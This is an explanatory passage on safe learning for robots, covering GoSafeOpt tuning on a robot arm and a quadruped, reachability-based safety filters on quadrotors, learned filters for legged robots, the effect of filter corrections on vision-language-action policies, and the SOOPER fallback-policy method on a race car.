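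In the pendulum experiment, Baumann and colleagues scored interrupted trials as zero for both performance and safety. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* warns that fixed penalties for failed trials need care, because they can create a sudden drop in a function that the Gaussian process assumes is smooth. GoSafeOpt's standard procedure avoids this by leaving the scores of interrupted trials out of the model.

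If the arm completes a trial at setting 6 without needing the fallback, 6 joins the safe set, and the arm can now also recover from the states recorded during that trial. Local exploration then starts around 6 and spreads towards 5 and 7. The search ends when local exploration has finished and every setting outside the safe set has led to an interruption that the current fallbacks still could not prevent.

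### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, no trial in the whole search breaks a safety limit. The central step is to show that the fallback can recover from every state in which the computer triggers it. This depends on several assumptions:

- The engineers know at least one safe setting at the start.
- The functions for performance and safety are smooth enough, and the engineers know the limits on their norm and slope.
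- They also know how far the robot can move between checks.
- The measured state contains everything that affects what the robot does next.
- Safety depends on the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to a wall, and not on a total that builds up.

The second assumption includes the unknown smoothness bound from SafeOpt and adds a slope limit for the robot's states. The last assumption excludes limits on quantities such as total motor wear. The robot could stay within its wear limit before the switch, and the fallback could stay within it afterward, but their combined wear could still exceed it.

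The proof gives a weaker guarantee of finding the best setting. GoSafeOpt can enter a new region only if some setting there keeps the robot near states that its fallbacks already cover. Settings 1 and 6 are far apart, but GoSafeOpt can jump between them if they move the arm along nearly the same path. If 6 sent the arm along a very different path, the computer would interrupt the trial even if that path were safe. Sukhija and colleagues expect the method to suit many practical tasks despite this limit, since good controllers often visit similar states.

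### The robot-arm experiments

The researchers tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, first in simulation and then on the real arm. For the path-following tasks, they compared it with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for tuning more settings.

| Task | Settings tuned | Runs and trials per run | Safety with GoSafeOpt | Safety with SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
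| Reaching a point, simulated | 2 | 20 runs of 200 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Following a path, simulated | 4 | 20 runs of 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Following a path near a wall, real arm | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | 100% | 100% |

The reaching task provides the clearest evidence of a jump between safe regions. The researchers tested a grid of settings in simulation, so they knew that a separate safe region existed. SafeOpt never reached it and barely improved on its starting controller. GoSafeOpt reached it, and its best score was within 0.007 of the best on the grid.

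A safety rate of 99.9 percent would mean about four unsafe trials out of 4,000. All the failures happened during local exploration, so the fallback did not cause them. Sukhija and colleagues had already set the confidence bounds at four standard deviations. If the model had been correct, even 4,000 trials at the very edge of those bounds would have produced about 0.1 failures on average. The Gaussian process's bounds were therefore probably too narrow. The researchers noticed that performance and safety changed unevenly with the settings in this task, and they suggest wider bounds, which would slow the search.

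In the simulated path-following task, GoSafeOpt performed about as well as the rival method that allows failures. That method averaged more than 15 unsafe trials, while GoSafeOpt had none.

On the real arm, the computer tuned the stiffness in three directions. The search started from 0.6 in every direction and could go up to 1.2, with 1 matching the manufacturer's controller. The arm measured its state 250 times a second, and the computer checked whether to intervene 100 times a second. In one global trial, the arm moved towards the wall and the fallback steered it away. GoSafeOpt found a considerably better controller than SafeOptSwarm did, and this controller followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's. GoSafeOpt chose 1.2, the highest value allowed, in both directions along the path, so a better setting may lie outside the range.

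The researchers could not show that the real task had separate safe regions. Their practical version of the algorithm starts global exploration before finishing local exploration, so it can also jump to settings that SafeOptSwarm would have reached with more trials. The real-arm result therefore shows that watched trials can speed up a search, but not that GoSafeOpt crossed an unsafe band on hardware. The earlier pendulum experiment is better evidence of such a crossing.

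The hardware also met the assumptions only approximately. The state description included only the position and velocity of the arm's end, but a seven-joint arm can hold its end in the same place with the elbow in different positions, which might affect what it does next. The researchers also replaced the full fallback check with a faster one that uses preset distances, which they chose with a simulator and refined in careful trials on the arm. Three searches without a violation do little to test these choices, because the formula for failure-free runs still gives a 95 percent upper bound of 63 percent on the chance that a search includes a violation.

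### Tuning a walking robot across gaits

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1's controller uses a model of the robot to calculate the joint torques needed for each step. Friction and motor behaviour make the real joints deviate from the plan, so the controller adds a correction. GoSafeOpt tuned the gains that determine how strongly the controller corrects errors in joint angle and speed.

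The best gains depend on the gait, so the researchers treated the gait as a context. They described it with five numbers: the duration of a stride, the share of the stride each foot spends on the ground, and the timing of three legs relative to the fourth. Their trot has a 0.5-second stride with each foot on the ground half the time, and their crawl has a 1.2-second stride with each foot on the ground three quarters of the time.

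A trial counted as safe if the joints never strayed too far from their planned positions. This deviation is easy to measure continuously, but it only indirectly reflects what the engineers want to prevent, such as a fall. When the computer intervened, it switched to fallback gains from an earlier safe trial, so the robot kept walking instead of stopping mid-stride.

In simulation, the researchers weakened the motors and added other joint disturbances to imitate the difference between model and robot. They tuned the trot first and then the crawl, with ten runs for each method. For the trot, GoSafeOpt found better gains than SafeOpt and nearly matched an ordinary optimizer with no safety rule. The ordinary optimizer broke the limit in 4.7 percent of trot trials and 8 percent of crawl trials, and the safe methods never did. For the crawl, the contextual versions of SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt, which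 could use the trot data, found better gains than the versions that started afresh, and contextual GoSafeOpt did best.

The researchers repeated the sequence three times on the real robot, again without a violation. They report that 50 learning steps were enough to find good gains for the trot and the crawl. The tuned controller followed the planned joint movements much more closely in both gaits and reduced motor vibration.

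When crawling, the robot performed much worse with the trot gains than with gains tuned for crawling. The measurements from the trot were more useful than the gains themselves, because the Gaussian process could use them to predict which gains might suit the crawl.

The algorithm keeps a separate safe set and separate fallbacks for each gait, so a robot that has learned to recover while trotting still needs a set of gains already known to be safe for crawling before it can explore that gait.

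Widmer and colleagues also tried the tuned controller in conditions not used for tuning. They pushed the robot and put socks on its feet to make them slip. With the tuned gains, it recovered from the pushes and stayed stable with the socks on, while with the original gains it tended to crash. These were demonstrations without reported success rates, so they suggest a wider operating range but do not validate it.

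The model also produced what the researchers call "reasonably good" gains for two gaits it had not been trained on. One was a flying trot, which has the same leg timing as the ordinary trot, a slightly longer stride and less time on the ground. The other was a pronk, in which all four legs move together. The pronk is the harder test because its leg timing differs from both training gaits. The computer had not built up a safe set for either new gait, so the guarantee that covers the search did not apply to these gains.

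Widmer and colleagues warn that badly chosen parameters for the fallback check can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it altogether.

### Later approaches to gaps and fallbacks

Newer work still has trouble reaching separate safe regions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a policy by checking it against many plausible models of the robot and requiring it to meet the safety limit in all of them. They tested a version of the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres. Across three runs, the method improved on the starting policy and kept collision costs within the limit. Their proof guarantees only that the learner finds a policy close to the best of those it can reach from the initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe changes. The car could therefore miss a better way of driving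 that no such series reaches, just as SafeOpt misses setting 6.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a method that reaches separate regions by relaxing the safety test. It can approve a setting based on an upper confidence bound, so uncertainty makes a distant setting more likely to pass. The paper also derives a formula for how likely an approved setting is to be safe. By that formula, a bound one standard deviation above the mean guarantees only a 16 percent chance of safety. A 90 percent chance requires a bound about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, which makes the test pessimistic again. The relaxed test suits problems where unsafe trials do little harm or where most settings are safe anyway, but it would be a poor choice for an arm next to a wall.

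*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another fallback. A warning system checks the robot's plan ahead of time and triggers a backup controller when the plan enters a region the system has learned to treat as suspect. The controller steers the robot towards a stored trajectory that was safe before. Like GoSafeOpt, this method needs earlier data close to the robot's current state, so the stored trajectories have to be varied enough for one to be within reach. In tests, the backup reduced errors.

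*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make the fallback work from more states. It starts with a controller that provably keeps the robot inside a small set of states, then trains a second policy to return the robot to that set from further away. The second policy does not need its own proof, because a state counts as recoverable only if a simulated run from it reaches the set safely and in time. This could let a robot explore movements that GoSafeOpt would interrupt, but the method needs a model that predicts the robot's movements, which GoSafeOpt was designed to work without.

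## Safety limits that tighten when the model is wrong: reachability on a quadrotor

GoSafeOpt takes its fallbacks from completed trials, so they cover only states close to those the robot has already passed through. Engineers who have even a rough model of how the robot moves can use reachability analysis before the first trial. It computes the states from which the robot can still avoid failure under the worst disturbance they consider possible, and the commands that would save it. The real disturbance may be worse, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used quadrotors to test whether a robot can detect this in time to protect itself.

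### Where the robot can still stop

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. Its brakes slow it at 3 metres per second squared on a good floor, and the engineers believe that slopes, worn tyres and damp patches together could reduce this by at most 1. That leaves an assured braking, a, of 2 metres per second squared. From speed v, the robot needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 1 metre when v is 2 metres per second. If a slippery floor halves the assured braking to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from the same speed.

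The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed from which the robot can stop before the wall. On the slippery floor, it no longer includes a speed of 2 metres per second at 1.5 metres from the wall.

Reachability analysis also gives each state a value. This is the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it responded as well as possible and the disturbance did as much harm as possible. For a robot facing a wall at distance d, the value is the gap left when it stops:

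V = d − v²/(2a)

| State | Value with assured braking of 2 | Value with assured braking of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres away at 2 metres per second | 2 metres | 1 metre |
| 1.5 metres away at 2 metres per second | 0.5 metres | −0.5 metres |
| 1.5 metres away at 1 metre per second | 1.25 metres | 1 metre |

Few robots have such a simple formula. For the others, a computer divides the states into a grid and works backwards from the failure states. It treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game that always picks the most harmful force within its bounds, while the controller picks the best response. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation describes this game. A controller that can withstand the worst disturbance can also handle any milder one.

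### Free inside the set, overruled at its edge

The value can be used to build a safety filter. While the value is above zero, the robot carries out whatever the learning program proposes. When it reaches zero, the filter instead applies the action that does the most to raise it. The robot facing the wall may drive in any way until its stopping distance equals the remaining distance, and then it has to brake fully. This kind of filter, which engineers call least restrictive, works with any learning program, even a very bad one.

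All of this depends on the disturbance bound. A wide bound gives a small safe set, perhaps too small for the robot to learn anything useful. A narrow bound gives the robot more room, but the filter may then act too late.

In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, 2014), the robot measures the disturbance while it learns. The computer subtracts the acceleration its model predicts from the measured acceleration and treats the difference as the disturbance in that state. A Gaussian process, the type of model SafeOpt uses for scores, then estimates the disturbance in every other state. The estimate plus or minus two standard deviations becomes the new bound, and the computer recalculates the safe set from it.

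The new bound can still be wrong, especially in states with few measurements. The grid calculation is also too slow to repeat after every measurement. The researchers therefore added a live check that runs between recalculations.

### Checking the model while the robot moves

The live check compares each measured disturbance with the bound and calculates a reliability margin. The margin is 1 if the measurement falls in the middle of the bound, 0 on the edge, and negative outside. In the flight tests, the computer reacted when the margin dropped to 0.1. It then set the limit to the value of the robot's current state and kept the robot out of states with lower values until it had a new model.

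Suppose the robot is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, so its value is 1.5 metres. The model allows the disturbance to reduce braking by between 0 and 1 metre per second squared, and the robot measures a reduction of 0.96. That is 0.04 from the edge of the bound, and a measurement in the middle would be 0.5 from it, so the margin is 0.04 divided by 0.5, or 0.08. The limit rises from 0 to 1.5 metres, and the filter brakes immediately.

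If the floor gets slicker towards the wall and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it stops after 2 metres, half a metre short of the wall. Without the live check, the filter would not have started braking until the wall was 1 metre away, and the robot would have hit it at about 1.4 metres per second.

The tighter limit does not always leave enough room to stop. At 3 metres per second, a limit of 1.5 metres would make the robot start braking 3.75 metres from the wall, but on the slick floor it would need 4.5 metres to stop.

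States with the same value form a contour, like points of equal height on a map. Akametalu and colleagues showed that the robot stays safe if the disturbance bound is correct everywhere along at least one contour between the robot's current value and zero, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. An ordinary reachability filter relies on the bound being correct along the zero contour. The live check makes the robot respond earlier, when there may still be a contour below it where the bound is correct.

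### The cart-pole and the first quadrotor flights

A filter can also interfere with learning. A learning program that does not account for the filter keeps steering towards the edge of the safe set, and control switches rapidly between the program and the filter. Akametalu and colleagues added to the program's score a penalty that rises steeply as the robot nears the limit. They tested it in simulation on a cart that had to swing a pole upright and balance it without leaving a one-metre track. In 100-second runs, the program with the penalty learned the task sooner, and the filter intervened less often.

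To test the live check, they flew a real quadrotor, controlling only its altitude. For 60 seconds, they set target altitudes that approached and passed the drone's limits of 0.5 and 2.8 metres above the floor. On the first flight, the computer used a cautious bound and the filter kept the drone away from the unsafe regions. The computer then used the flight data to calculate a larger safe set, which turned out to be too large.

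Five seconds into the next flight, the measured disturbance came close to the edge of the new bound, and the computer tightened the limit. It did this several times, and the drone stayed inside the tightened set. The data from that flight produced a third safe set, larger than the cautious one but smaller than the overly optimistic one.

In a harder test, the initial bound was ten times narrower than before, so the model was wrong everywhere. The drone hit the ground twice with an ordinary reachability filter, but never with the live check. The computer detected the mismatch immediately and kept tightening the limit until the drone had retreated to the safest state the computer had identified. It then calculated a new model, which restored the drone's normal amount of room.

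The guarantee did not cover this flight because the disturbance was already outside the bound. The flight shows that retreating can still prevent a crash in that case, but the evidence is a single comparison on one drone. The drone also had to stop following its target until the new model was ready.

### Free fall, a changing model and a fan

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) develops the method further. Its live check calculates the probability that the bound is correct in the current state, given all measurements so far. If the probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over. The learning program can regain control as soon as new measurements restore confidence, without waiting for a new model.

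They also derived a stronger check, which calculates the probability that the bound is correct along a whole contour. This gives a minimum probability that the robot stays safe for all future time, but it requires evaluating many states jointly, and the numerical methods could handle only about 25. They therefore used the local check in flight, and its guarantee covers only the current moment.

In one experiment, the drone started in mid-air with an untrained controller. The controller's settings were all zero, so it let the drone fall. The filter applied full thrust near the floor and brought the drone to a hover. For a while, control switched back and forth between the controller and the filter. This slowed learning, because the controller learns from the results of its own commands and the drone was rarely carrying them out. After about 40 seconds, the controller got the drone to climb.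 By 60 seconds, the drone was roughly following its target height, which alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and the filter stepped in only during fast descents. The drone never crashed. The researchers had switched off the live check and the recalculation, so this flight tested only the basic filter with a cautious bound.

Both were on for another flight. After ten seconds, the computer used the new data to recalculate the safe set, which took about two seconds. The new set was too large, and the live check repeatedly kept the drone from descending to the lower target. After 20 seconds of data, the computer calculated a better set, and the drone followed its target again, with more freedom than at the start and no further interventions due to lost confidence.

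In the last experiment, a lighter quadrotor had been flying for about 45 seconds when the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, a disturbance the designers had not planned for. Without the live check, the drone repeatedly struck the ground, even though the original bound was generous. With the check, the filter took over near the floor and the drone avoided that area for the rest of the flight.

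The fan violated the method's assumption that the disturbance depends only on the drone's state, because the drone now met a different force at the same altitude and speed. The live check still worked because it used current measurements and because the airflow grew stronger towards the floor, so the drone could detect the change before it was in serious danger. A disturbance that reached full strength at once might not leave enough time to respond.

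The bounds also cover 95 percent of the plausible disturbances in each state separately. The edge of a safe set contains many states, so the chance of an error somewhere along it can be higher than 5 percent. As with SafeOpt's constant β, the percentage does not measure the risk of the whole flight.

### Filters learned from cameras and laser scanners

For these flights, the safe set had only two or three dimensions: altitude, vertical speed and, in the 2014 study, rotor speed. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which rules out this method for a walking robot that has to find obstacles in camera images. Newer filters use a neural network trained to estimate the value instead.

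Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, trained such a network for the Unitree Go1, the four-legged robot that GoSafeOpt tuned. Its inputs include a laser scan of the surroundings and bounds on the current disturbance, which the robot estimates from its recent commands and movements. If the robot's feet start to slip, the bounds widen and the filter intervenes earlier, much as the quadrotor's did. The same filter worked with several walking controllers without retraining and prevented collisions when a person deliberately steered the robot towards obstacles. The mathematical guarantee applies to the exact value, but the network only approximates it.

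In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained a safety filter for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall. The filter uses camera images, laser (LiDAR) scans, or both. It can change the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, while the robot's own controller moves the joints.

The safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre. The network is trained to give each state a value equal to the smaller of its current margin and the best value the robot can reach in the next step. If the robot is 1.8 metres from a bin, its margin is 0.8 metres. But if even its best command leads to a state with a value of −0.1, the current state's value is also −0.1. After this is repeated over many steps, the network can predict danger well before the robot reaches it.

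Li trained the filters in a simulated copy of the laboratory, then fine-tuned them on 157 trajectories that people recorded by steering the real robot with a remote control. The tests on the real robot used ten fixed arrangements, each with a bin close to the robot's straight path.

| Filter input | Success and collision rates in simulation | On the robot before fine-tuning | On the robot after fine-tuning |
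|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% and 49% | 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| Camera | 72% and 30% | 20% and 80% | 40% and 50% |
| LiDAR | 79% and 20% | 50% and 30% | 70% and 10% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 79% and 18% | 60% and 20% | 80% and 10% |

The simulated scenes contained zero to two bins, so they were not the same test as the real scenes. Still, the camera filter's performance clearly dropped the most in the move to the real robot. Fine-tuning improved every filter, and combining camera and LiDAR worked best.

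One collision in ten runs gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 39 percent on the collision rate, even if the runs were independent. With the best filter, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 metres from the centre of the bin, although training had defined anything within 1 metre as failure. A correctly calculated safe set would have kept the robot out of that zone as long as the disturbance stayed within its bounds.

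Li's training equations also leave out the opponent and give each command one definite next state, so the learned value includes no allowance for a worst-case push or slip. If an unfamiliar object appears in the camera image, the network still produces a value, and the filter has no live check on whether that value is reliable.

Even a calculated filter can fail if it relies on outdated observations. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 90 percent of runs without a filter and in 90.5 percent with a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. Updating the obstacle's position at every step reduced the collision rate to 30.5 percent.

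### What corrections do to a trained policy

Many robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. If a filter pushes the arm away from an obstacle, the arm may end up somewhere that no demonstration covered. The policy may not work from there, so the robot could avoid the collision but fail the task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real arm with an obstacle in its way. Without a filter, a model called π0.5 put a sponge into a basket in 30 percent of 20 attempts and collided in all 20. With a filter it never collided, but its success rate fell to 5 percent. Its success rate in closing a drawer fell from 45 to 5 percent. With the filter, another model, GR00T N1.5, dropped from 70 to 40 percent on the drawer but did slightly better on the sponge.

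Filtering can raise the success rate by preventing collisions that would ruin a task. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, it raised the rate from 51 to 87 percent in one group of tasks but lowered it from 63.5 to 45.5 percent in another.

One solution is to slow the robot down without changing its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a filter called PACS. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and PACS turns it into a smooth path. Before each small step, PACS uses reachability analysis to calculate all the space that the robot and a nearby person could occupy while the robot takes the step and then brakes to a stop. If unsafe contact is possible, the robot instead carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. It stops on the intended path and continues from there once the person has moved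 away.

The policy's inputs include camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the robot down does not give the policy unfamiliar inputs. When the robot sorted blocks next to a person, PACS succeeded in 80 percent of 30 runs. A control barrier function, a common filter that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set, succeeded in 43 percent because it often pushed the arm off course. Without a filter, the policy completed 77 percent of the runs but broke the safety rule in every one.

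Across all the real tasks, which also included feeding and taking blocks from a person's hand, the average success rate was 80 percent with PACS and 79 percent without it. PACS had no recorded safety violations. Its guarantee assumes known limits on how fast people move and on errors in measuring their positions.

Braking works well when the obstacle is a hand that will soon move, but if it is a box, the robot stops in front of it and waits indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

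Huang and colleagues therefore let the filter push the arm off its path and changed the training data. Every model learned from 200 demonstrations per task, including the same 50 ordinary ones. For the other 150, the researchers compared more ordinary demonstrations with two alternatives. In one, people completed the task along varied paths, such as curves to the left or right, with no obstacle present. In the other, they steered around an obstacle in several ways. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

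| Additional demonstrations | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Steering around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The varied paths helped even though those demonstrations contained no obstacles. This supports the idea that the robot mainly needed experience of completing the task from unusual positions. When the researchers changed the obstacle's size, type or location, both alternatives still beat ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points in every test.

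The filter was still necessary even with better demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in the sponge task in 80 percent of runs after training on varied paths and in 65 percent after training on obstacle avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent.

The objection is weaker for policies that learn by trial and error with the filter already in place, because their training includes the filter's corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a policy can eventually perform as well as the best policy that is always safe. In the paper's simulated tests, the filtered policies broke no safety limit during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

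The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that uses the largest possible safe set and changes a command only if the command would take the robot outside that set. It does not address how long learning takes, so it is consistent with the slow start of the untrained quadrotor. It also requires the filter to stay the same throughout, so it does not cover one that tightens its limits during a flight.

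## Improving a simulator-trained driving policy on a real race car: SOOPER

The quadrotor's filter kept the drone off the floor but did not help it complete its task. Many robots have a more useful fallback, an older policy that does the job slowly and carefully. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, used such a policy to let a remote-controlled race car practise driving around obstacles. Their algorithm, SOOPER, sets a limit on damage for each attempt. The car may try a new way of driving as long as it could still switch to the old policy and finish within that limit.

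### An earlier attempt with a walking robot

Researchers had already used fallback policies while training legged robots, which fall easily as they practise. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram four-legged robot, two policies. A learning policy practised the task, and a recovery policy took over when the robot came close to falling, spreading its feet to steady it. The researchers set the criteria for "close" by hand, such as a body tilt of more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees) or a sideways speed above 0.5 metres per second.

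In simulation, the recovery policy gave control back only when a simplified model predicted that the learner would stay out of danger for a set number of steps. Predicting 20 steps (0.32 seconds) ahead instead of none cut the falls in one task from 551 to 204, but the recovery policy was in control almost twice as often. On the real robot, this prediction took too much computing, so the recovery policy kept control for one second instead.

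| Task on the real robot | Practice time | Total hardware time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 94 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 87 minutes | 0 | Feet 40.9% closer |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 115 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps instead of two |

The study's headline figure of fewer than five falls in 115 minutes covers only the balancing task. According to Yang and colleagues, the robot spent 87 of those minutes walking back to its starting position. The recovery policy controlled 82.5 percent of the steps at first and still controlled 67.5 percent by the end. In the efficient-walking task, its share fell from 20 percent to almost nothing, which is better evidence that the learner had become safe by itself.

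Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes failed to save the robot. A poor recovery policy can even be worse than having none. In simulations for *SafeExplorer* (2026), a two-legged walker with poor recovery policies fell about three times as many times as one using an ordinary learning program with no recovery policy.

The A1's recovery policy could steady the robot but not carry out its task, and people had to set the thresholds at which it took over. SOOPER's fallback policy can finish the task, and the algorithm uses data to determine when to switch to it.

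### The cautious starting policy

SOOPER starts with a policy, called the policy prior, that was trained in a simulator or on old recordings. This policy might drive the race car in a wide detour around the obstacles, which is slow but leaves room for errors in the simulator.

For their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy with SPiDR. This method simulates many versions of the robot, for example with different friction or motor strength, and adds a penalty wherever the same action leads to different results across versions. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where an error in the simulator would matter.

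SOOPER assumes that the starting policy would stay within the budget under every model consistent with what is known at the beginning. The quadrotor filter's safe sets also account for the worst case, but SOOPER's assumption is about the total cost of a whole attempt, or episode, rather than individual states.

For the race car, the cost has two parts. Touching an obstacle adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a crash at twice the speed adds four times as much. Each time step outside the permitted area adds 1.

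### The switching rule

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come. The new policy may act only if

cost so far + estimated future cost < d

where d is the budget. The estimate assumes that the car takes the proposed action once and then follows the cautious policy to the end. It has two parts: the cost predicted by a model learned from driving data, and a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty along that route.

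Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already used 6.

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | New |
| Less familiar state | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 10.5 | Cautious |
| Same state after more data | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 9.5 | New |

In the familiar state the estimate is 3, so the new policy acts. In the less familiar one the estimate is 4.5, so the cautious policy takes over, even though the model predicts the same cost in both states. As later data reduce the penalty, the new policy may then act in states where it previously could not, without anyone changing the budget.

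The estimate of 10.5 is for taking the proposed action before switching to the cautious policy. Switching immediately is still within the limit, because the previous check approved the last action only after accounting for the cost of following the cautious policy from wherever that action was likely to lead. Before the first action, the assumption about the starting policy provides the same assurance. Once the cautious policy takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends.

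The full rule also discounts later costs. It multiplies a cost at step t by γ raised to the power t, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a collision at step 100 would count 37 percent as much as the same collision at the start. A car that chooses 60 actions per second reaches step 100 in less than two seconds, so the choice of γ can matter a lot. The experiments measured total costs without discounting, which is stricter.

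### Bold training inside a learned model

SOOPER models the car with several neural networks, each trained to predict what the car will do next. It uses the average of their predictions as its own prediction and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. After every episode, SOOPER updates the networks and trains the new policy on drives they simulate, where a crash does no harm.

In these simulated drives, the policy gets extra reward for entering states where the networks disagree. If a familiar route is worth 20 and an unfamiliar one is worth 18 plus a bonus of 3, the policy will learn to prefer the unfamiliar route. The real car will then attempt that route as far as the switching rule allows, and the data will improve the model whether or not the route turns out to be good.

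Like SafeOpt's flights near the edge of its safe set, these attempts can show that a policy which looked too risky is safe. Earlier methods often ignored the task while they first enlarged the safe set, so the robot could perform arbitrarily badly during that phase. SOOPER's bonus lets the robot work on the task and enlarge the safe set at the same time.

A simulated drive ends as soon as the switching rule would call the cautious policy. Its final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. Suppose the new policy finds a shortcut worth 50 that would trigger the switch, and the estimate for the cautious policy from there is 20. If the simulated drive continued, training would reward the new policy for a shortcut the real car would never be allowed to finish. Because the drive ends with a reward of 20 instead, the policy learns to take an allowed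 route worth 35.

Yang and colleagues discouraged use of their recovery policy by subtracting a fixed penalty of 1 for each step it controlled. In SOOPER, nobody has to choose such a penalty, because the final reward depends on how well the cautious fallback policy would do. If that policy is the best available option, the new policy loses little reward by switching to it.

Wendl and colleagues tested this by letting simulated drives continue past the switch. On a cart-pole task and the simulated race car, the policy trained this way still incurred high costs. When drives ended at the switch, the policy's costs fell and the car switched to the cautious policy less often as training went on.

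### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns safety. With a probability that the user chooses, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the earliest ones. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- The starting policy meets the budget under every model considered possible at the outset.
- The robot's true behaviour is smooth enough, and it always lies within the learned model's confidence bounds.
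- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution and simply add to the robot's next state.

The second assumption relies on an unknown smoothness bound, as SafeOpt does, and here the bound helps set the uncertainty penalty. The theoretical penalty also contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 if γ is 0.99. A penalty that large would probably keep the cautious policy in control almost all the time. In the experiments, the researchers treated the penalty's strength as an adjustable setting.

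The second theorem concerns performance. It compares SOOPER with the best safe policy in each episode and adds up the differences in reward, a sum known as regret. The theorem bounds the regret after N episodes by a quantity proportional to

Γ^(7/2) × √N

Here Γ measures how much the data could still reveal about the robot. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average difference, and SOOPER would approach the best safe policy. But Γ grows with the amount of data. The bound shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, so the result is useful only when the robot's behaviour is fairly regular.

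This theorem also assumes that, from any state, the starting policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Suppose the fastest route goes through a narrow gap that the cautious starting policy cannot drive through cleanly. Switching to that policy inside the gap would have a high expected cost, so the rule would keep the car out, even if the new policy could handle the gap perfectly. Wendl and colleagues say that when the assumption fails, SOOPER finds only the best policy that always lets the car switch back within the cost limit. GoSafeOpt similarly could not use a safe path that its fallbacks did not cover.

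Both proofs assume a model with reliable confidence bounds, such as a Gaussian process with the right settings. The experiments used several neural networks, which can all agree and still be wrong, especially when trained on the same data. The researchers found the networks' uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but the proofs don't establish this.

### Comparisons in simulation

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a cart-pole and a race car. They trained each starting policy with one version of the physics and then continued learning with another. For the race car, only the second version modelled the interaction between tyres and ground. This is a fair imitation of moving from a simple simulator to a real car, although both versions were computer models.

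They compared SOOPER with three other methods, all of which began with the same starting policy:

- SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), also switches to a backup policy. It judges how much worse a proposed action is than the backup's own choice, whereas SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost.
- CRPO works on the reward while the policy meets the cost limit and on the cost when it does not.
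- Primal-Dual puts a price on cost and raises the price when the policy exceeds the limit.

CRPO and Primal-Dual are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but they do not guarantee safety during training. They are still a relevant comparison because engineers would commonly use such methods to improve a simulator-trained policy.

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and on each it performed at least about as well as any other method that met the budget. In a further test, the policy had to balance a pole using three small grayscale images, without direct measurements of position or speed. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was the only method that met the budget throughout that test.

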